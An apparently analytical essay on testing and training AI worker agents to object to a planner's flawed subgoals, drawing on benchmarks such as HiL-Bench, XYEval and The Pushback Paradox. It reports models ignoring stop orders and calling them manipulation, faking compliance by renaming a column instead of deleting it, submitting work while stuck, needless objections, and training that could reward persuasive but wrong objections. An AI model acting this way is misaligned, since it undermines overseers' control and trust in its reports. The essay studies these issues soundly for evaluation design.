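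*XYEval* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether agents go along with bad advice. It runs each task in a control version and in a version where the user adds a misleading suggestion, and a judge model counts how often the agent disagrees and how often it complies. Both rates were negligible in the control versions, except in one set of tasks where clarification is a normal part of the work. The control is needed to tell whether an agent that often disagrees is noticing bad advice or is just argumentative.

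The results should give the hit rate and the needless-objection rate separately, and break the hit rate down by severity. Suppose the worker catches 197 of 246 flawed subgoals, or 80%. If missed, 200 of the flaws would each waste about an hour, and the worker catches 172 of these. The other 46 would each waste 10 hours, and it catches only 25, or 54%. The 21 serious misses then account for 210 of the 238 hours lost, which the overall hit rate doesn't show.

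### How many subgoals the test needs

If the true rate is r and the test contains n independent subgoals, the measured rate will usually (95% of the time) fall within about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of it. To measure a rate to within a margin m, the designer therefore needs

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m².

Measuring a needless-objection rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 sound subgoals (n = 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.0001). Measuring a hit rate of 80% takes about 250 flawed subgoals for a margin of 5 points, or about 60 for a margin of 10. If only 5% of a workflow's subgoals are flawed, judges would have to read about 5,000 to find 250, which is a good reason to write contrast pairs instead.

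A clean result from a small test is weak evidence. If the worker makes no needless objections on 150 sound subgoals, its true rate could still be about 2%, since the upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of sound subgoals tested. A small test is still enough to catch a very bad worker. One that objects to 15 of 100 sound subgoals almost certainly has a needless-objection rate above 8%.

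Subgoals from the same project also tend to produce the same mistakes, so they provide less information than the formula assumes. If they come in groups of g with a within-group correlation of c, the designer should multiply n by 1 + (g − 1)c. With 10 subgoals per project and a correlation of 0.1, n rises from 750 to about 1,400. Sampling fewer subgoals from each of more projects is usually less work than labelling twice as many.

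### HiL-Bench and knowing when to ask

No public benchmark seems to measure objections to a planner's subgoals in this way. The closest is probably *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Human annotators gave each task three to five "blockers", meaning gaps the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

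Agents can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. Agents discover many blockers only as they work. When the researchers removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database and its documentation, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

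In this table, an agent has solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
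| GPT-5.3-Codex, queries | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The low scores in the third column are partly due to strict scoring, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve the task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four independent blockers would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Still, the agents did not mention most of the software blockers, even though they were told in their instructions that a knowledgeable person was available.

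In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

The June 2026 leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* adds a few models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 24.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. GLM-5.1 asked about 42% of the blockers, but only 23% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about fewer of the blockers (18%), but more of its questions were relevant (56%). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 aren't on that leaderboard, so these scores may understate what current agents can do.

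The main drawback of HiL-Bench for testing a worker is that every task has blockers. Irrelevant questions lower an agent's score, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would interrupt someone whose request was clear. Its combined score also gives relevance and coverage equal weight, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. A designer could hide problems where the worker will find them only by doing the task, as HiL-Bench does, and add versions of the same tasks without those problems.

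### After the planner overrules an objection

Tests should also cover what the worker does after the planner overrules its objection. Suppose it objects to deleting the column and the planner replies "Do it anyway". If the planner has the authority to decide and the deletion is merely a bad idea, the worker should delete the column. If the planner replies that the billing team switched to a new column this morning, the worker should check that and then go ahead. If it then discovers that a payroll export also reads the column, it should object again, because this is new evidence. Repeating the first objection in different words would only waste the planner's time.

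The testers should compare the worker's actions with the instruction as well as reading its reply. An overruled worker might rename the column instead of deleting it and report that the job is done. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which looks for failures in agents' logs, gives a milder example. An agent does a simple sum itself although its prompt tells it to use a calculator tool. The answer is right, so anyone who checks only the result will think the agent followed instructions.

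The opposite fault is to notice a flaw and keep quiet because the planner is in charge. XYEval counts these cases separately on a set of customer-service tasks. In the category it labels "user authority", the rate of unexpressed disagreement ranged from about 2% to 10%. A test that checks only the final reply would record these cases as missed flaws, and the designer might then waste time trying to improve the worker's ability to notice flaws rather than its willingness to mention them.

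Being overruled might also make a worker object less often afterwards. To check, the designer can present a flawed subgoal after the planner has rejected three objections in a row, and compare the hit rate with the rate in a fresh conversation.

Earlier turns can affect whether an agent keeps to a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured how often agents did so when a manager ordered them to break it. In one setting, DeepSeek kept to the rule in 25% of cases if nobody had pressured it before, and in 95% if it had already resisted verbal pressure from a manager. Some of that rise could be due to selection, since the 95% includes only conversations where the model had already resisted once. Earlier pressure also made Kimi less likely to correct itself after breaking a rule. When asked a neutral follow-up question, it corrected itself in 62% of cases if it had broken the rule unprompted,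 but in 20% if an employee had talked it into the violation by citing costs.

A worker is right to hold firm when the rule forbids the action. But in an ordinary disagreement, such as one about a database column, it would be a problem if the worker became harder to overrule each time it defended its view.

### Objecting without becoming unstoppable

*The Pushback Paradox*, mentioned earlier for its finding that most models follow instructions against their own judgment, is about this tension. A model that resists bad instructions protects the user from mistakes but may also resist when the user needs to stop it.

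*The Pushback Paradox* turned the problem into a game with marshmallows. In one version, a model can take one marshmallow now or receive two after 15 rounds. The user orders it to take one now, and a model that obeys is exploitable. In the other version, a model that starts taking marshmallows at once gets one per round, 15 in all, while a model that waits until the end gets only three. Here the user orders it to wait, and obeying shows that the model can be stopped. Each of the 12 models played each version 20 times.

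Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited every time in both versions, so they ignored the order to act and obeyed the order to hold back. Opus 4.6 also ignored the order to act, but it obeyed the order to wait in only one of 20 trials. In 11 of the other 19 it described the order as a test or an attempt at manipulation. One release therefore changed the model from almost unstoppable to stoppable in this game, which is a good reason to repeat such tests whenever a developer updates the model underneath a worker. (Twenty out of 20 is less conclusive than it looks, because the true rate could still be as low as about 83%.)

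A low score doesn't always mean defiance. In 13 of its trials, Qwen3-30B waited through 14 rounds and then took a marshmallow in the last round, apparently thinking the game was over. The game also involves no real tools, and a model might behave differently if its choice deleted a file.

The paradox is less severe for a worker that objects in words. The benchmark scores only the action, so a model that explained why the order was a mistake and then obeyed would count as exploitable, just like one that obeyed without comment. The model that explains is much better for a planner, who gets a chance to reconsider and stays in control.

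When told to stop, the worker should stop first and explain any objection afterwards. Pausing before deleting a column loses a little time, but arguing while the planner is trying to halt a deletion could lose the data. The designer should test the worker with stop orders, including some that waste good work, and expect it to obey nearly all of them.

### What Claude Code's pauses show

Tests before release can't show how planners will react or how their requests will change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest published study of an agent stopping in everyday use, analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

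The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). The list has no category for telling users that their request was a mistake, although some objections may have been counted as choices between approaches. A low rate of objections in such data could mean that users make few mistakes or that the agent rarely points them out, and we can't tell which from these categories.

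Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also tend to involve more steps, so even an agent that stopped at random might stop more often on them. Claude itself classified the sessions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

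The pattern comes partly from training. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic explains that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent trained only by imitation would stop.

Users' interruptions may be more useful to a designer than the agent's pauses. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. If a planner interrupts to say "Not that column, billing needs it", judges can look at what the worker had read by then and decide whether it should already have objected. The interruption rate alone is harder to interpret. New Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, but experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, so they may have moved from checking each step in advance to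 stepping in when necessary.

### When planners stop reading

Planners change as they get used to a worker. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, over 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. On average, each reviewer approved 30.5% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose gradually from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last.

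Approval may have risen because the agents improved over those months, or because reviewers learned which of the agents' habits were harmless, so the rise doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. Yu and colleagues didn't check the quality of the approved code. Another limitation is that the study is about people approving an agent's finished work. A planner who got used to a worker in the same way could just as easily come to trust its objections more as ignore them.

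The reviewers' comments showed little sign of the change. They were about as long, varied, technical and constructive at the end as at the beginning. A classifier that used subtler features of their meaning to guess whether comments came from the later half scored 0.74, barely above the 0.71 for always guessing "later". A designer who wants to know whether planners still take objections seriously should therefore look at their decisions rather than their tone. Judges can sample overruled objections and work out what share were correct. If that share rises from 10% to 40% while the worker's test results stay the same, the planner has probably stopped reading the objections.

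In its post on agents, Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and suggests showing them the whole plan at the start. A planner may well read three doubts about a plan more carefully if they arrive together than if each one is a separate interruption. Raising doubts at the start works only for flaws that the worker can find before it begins, and HiL-Bench suggests that many don't appear until later.

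### Signs of drift

The suitable objection rate can change even if nobody modifies the worker. Three signs are worth watching for, and each has more than one likely cause.

| Sign | Likely causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The planner overrules more objections | The planner has stopped reading them, or the objections have got worse | Have judges label a sample of the overruled objections |
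| Flaws come to light late | A new kind of flaw, evidence that the worker couldn't see, or correct objections that the planner ignored | Go back to the subgoal and check what the worker had read and whether it objected |
| Fewer of the objections are needed | The planner makes fewer mistakes, or the worker has become less discerning | Run the original test again |

The original test is useful here because it stays fixed while the workflow changes. If the worker's error rates on it are the same as at release, the cause is probably in the planner or the project. If they are higher, somebody has probably changed the model, the prompt or the tools.

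A good worker can look bad when its planner improves, because a smaller share of its objections are needed. For a worker with a hit rate of 80% and a needless-objection rate of 2%, that share falls from 82% to 45% when the base rate of flaws drops from 10% to 2%. The base-rate correction described earlier fixes this. With a threshold of 5%, the worker should now object only when its uncorrected estimate is above about 22%.

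Some changes in the objection rate are due to chance. A team that assigns 500 subgoals a month and expects objections to 5% of them will usually see between 15 and 35 objections, so one month with 33 is no reason to retune anything. The designer also needs judges each month to read a few subgoals that drew no objection, since a worker that has stopped objecting generates no complaints until something breaks.

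### How outcome rewards creep back in

Once a worker is in use, the designer can see how its projects turn out and may be tempted to adjust it based on the results. Whether this amounts to an outcome reward depends on how much the designer uses those results to judge individual objections.

Outcomes don't bias the labels if judges consider only what the worker knew at the time and don't know what happened next. But outcomes can still bias which cases get labeled. If the judges label only subgoals from failed projects, the worker will learn from an unusual selection of flaws, even if each label is fair. Suppose the worker doesn't object to a weakened password rule, which then causes a break-in. The designer can respond by having judges label a random sample of all password subgoals, including those where nothing went wrong, without telling the judges about the break-in.

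Training only on records from successful projects is much riskier, although it looks like ordinary imitation. Suppose a worker receives 1,000 subgoals that involve a strict test. It objects to 100 of them, the planner usually drops the test, and 80 of those projects pass. It complies with the other 900, and 450 of those projects pass. If the designer keeps only the successes, objections make up 80 of 530 records, or 15% instead of 10%. In general,

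**new odds of objecting = old odds × (success rate after objecting / success rate after complying)**

Here the odds of an objection grow by a factor of 1.6. If the retrained worker produces each new batch of records and the designer filters it the same way, the objection rate rises to 22%, then 31%, 42% and 54%. This happens without anyone writing a reward, and it would happen even if every objection were wrong.

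The mathematics of reinforcement learning leads to the same place. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the direction that most increases the expected reward is

probability of success × average of ∇ log π(reply) over the successful replies,

where ∇ log π(reply) is the change to the model that makes a given reply more probable. The average is exactly what imitation training on the successful replies would follow, and the probability in front changes only the size of the step. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this equivalence for one way of generating a model's training samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing failed attempts from the data as "a form of reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning".

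The result is slightly weaker when the records come from human experts instead of the model being trained. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that, in this case, training on successful records maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. One round of filtering on old human records therefore makes the worker more likely to do whatever tended to precede success, but this effect can't build on itself unless the worker's own records are added later.

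Filtering objections by the planner's reaction has the same fault. If the designer drops every overruled objection, the worker learns to make objections that planners accept, which may be persuasive rather than correct.

### Why a threshold set by a person is safer

A designer might instead try five thresholds and keep the one under which projects went best. This lets results influence the worker. If objecting to strict tests helps projects pass, the designer may choose the lowest threshold even if it doesn't improve the work. But choosing among five thresholds can convey at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the results. Deciding whether to keep or drop each of 1,000 records can convey up to 1,000 bits, and that information is tied to particular objections.

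The threshold is also the same for every subgoal. Lowering it makes the worker raise more of the doubts it already has, but the worker can't learn from this that objecting to tests works better than objecting to deletions, or which wording persuades a planner. Choosing the threshold from judges' labels and the estimated losses, as in the earlier table of 400 subgoals, is still better. Past projects can help estimate how many hours a missed flaw wastes, because that estimate doesn't show which objections helped a project pass.

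A single threshold becomes less safe if the designer keeps retuning it. Choosing among five thresholds for each of ten categories of objection can convey up to about 23 bits of information per adjustment, or nearly 280 bits over a year of monthly adjustments. If one of the categories is "objections to tests", tuning it on project results will reward the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid. Keeping the best of several retrained workers each month has a similar effect, even if the training never uses results. A sensible precaution is to list in advance which measurements may be used to change the worker, and to leave out project success. The designer can still use project results to detect a problem and take the worker out of service while investigating.

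### What rewards for asking can gain

A study of clarifying questions gives some idea of how much is lost by giving up rewards altogether. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about incomplete software issues before a separate coding agent started work. (Vijayvargiya's earlier *Ambig-SWE* study only changed the prompt.) They first trained it on 3,000 examples of suitable questions, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues. The reward gave equal weight to four scores, which measured whether the questions avoided asking for information already in the issue, avoided being generic, could be answered by the user, and covered the kinds of information that matter most.

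They tested it on 250 incomplete issues, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Questions from | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI, supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, without the score for important information | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

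Supervised training closed about 9% of the gap between the incomplete and complete issues, and adding the reward closed 75%. But another language model had written the training questions, so the 9% isn't a fair measure of what a worker could learn from good human experts.

The reward never included whether the coding agent solved the issue, because running the agent for every set of questions would have taken too much computing. Results affected the reward only through the score for important information, which weighted six kinds of information by how strongly each had predicted success in 700 earlier attempts. Six fixed weights are closer to a threshold set by a person than to a reward for each result. Without that score, and so without any influence from results, the agent still solved 32.0% of issues. The 4.8-point difference from the result with the score could easily be chance with only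 250 issues.

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, on a larger model. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it gained up to one more point for the share of blockers it had found. It got better at asking and solved more tasks, including in the type of work it hadn't trained on. The rewards also imply a threshold for asking. Counting only the points for each question, asking raises the expected score when the chance of hitting a blocker is above 25%, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. With about four blockers per task, the final bonus lowers this threshold to about 15%.

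These rewards depend on blockers the annotators registered in advance, so the model can't raise its score by making the task easier. But ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an action credit for later rewards. In a real project, a worker that earned points for each flaw it found could earn more by steering the planner into mistakes.

CLARITI avoids this because it asks all its questions at once and the reward covers only those questions. A designer could train a worker in a similar way. Judges would score each objection before anyone knows how the project ends, based on whether the flaw is real, whether the evidence supports it and whether the planner can act on it. Each score should count only towards the objection it describes. The worker would then no longer be a pure imitator, and it might learn to write objections that impress the judges without being right, so the judges would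 have to check the billing code themselves.
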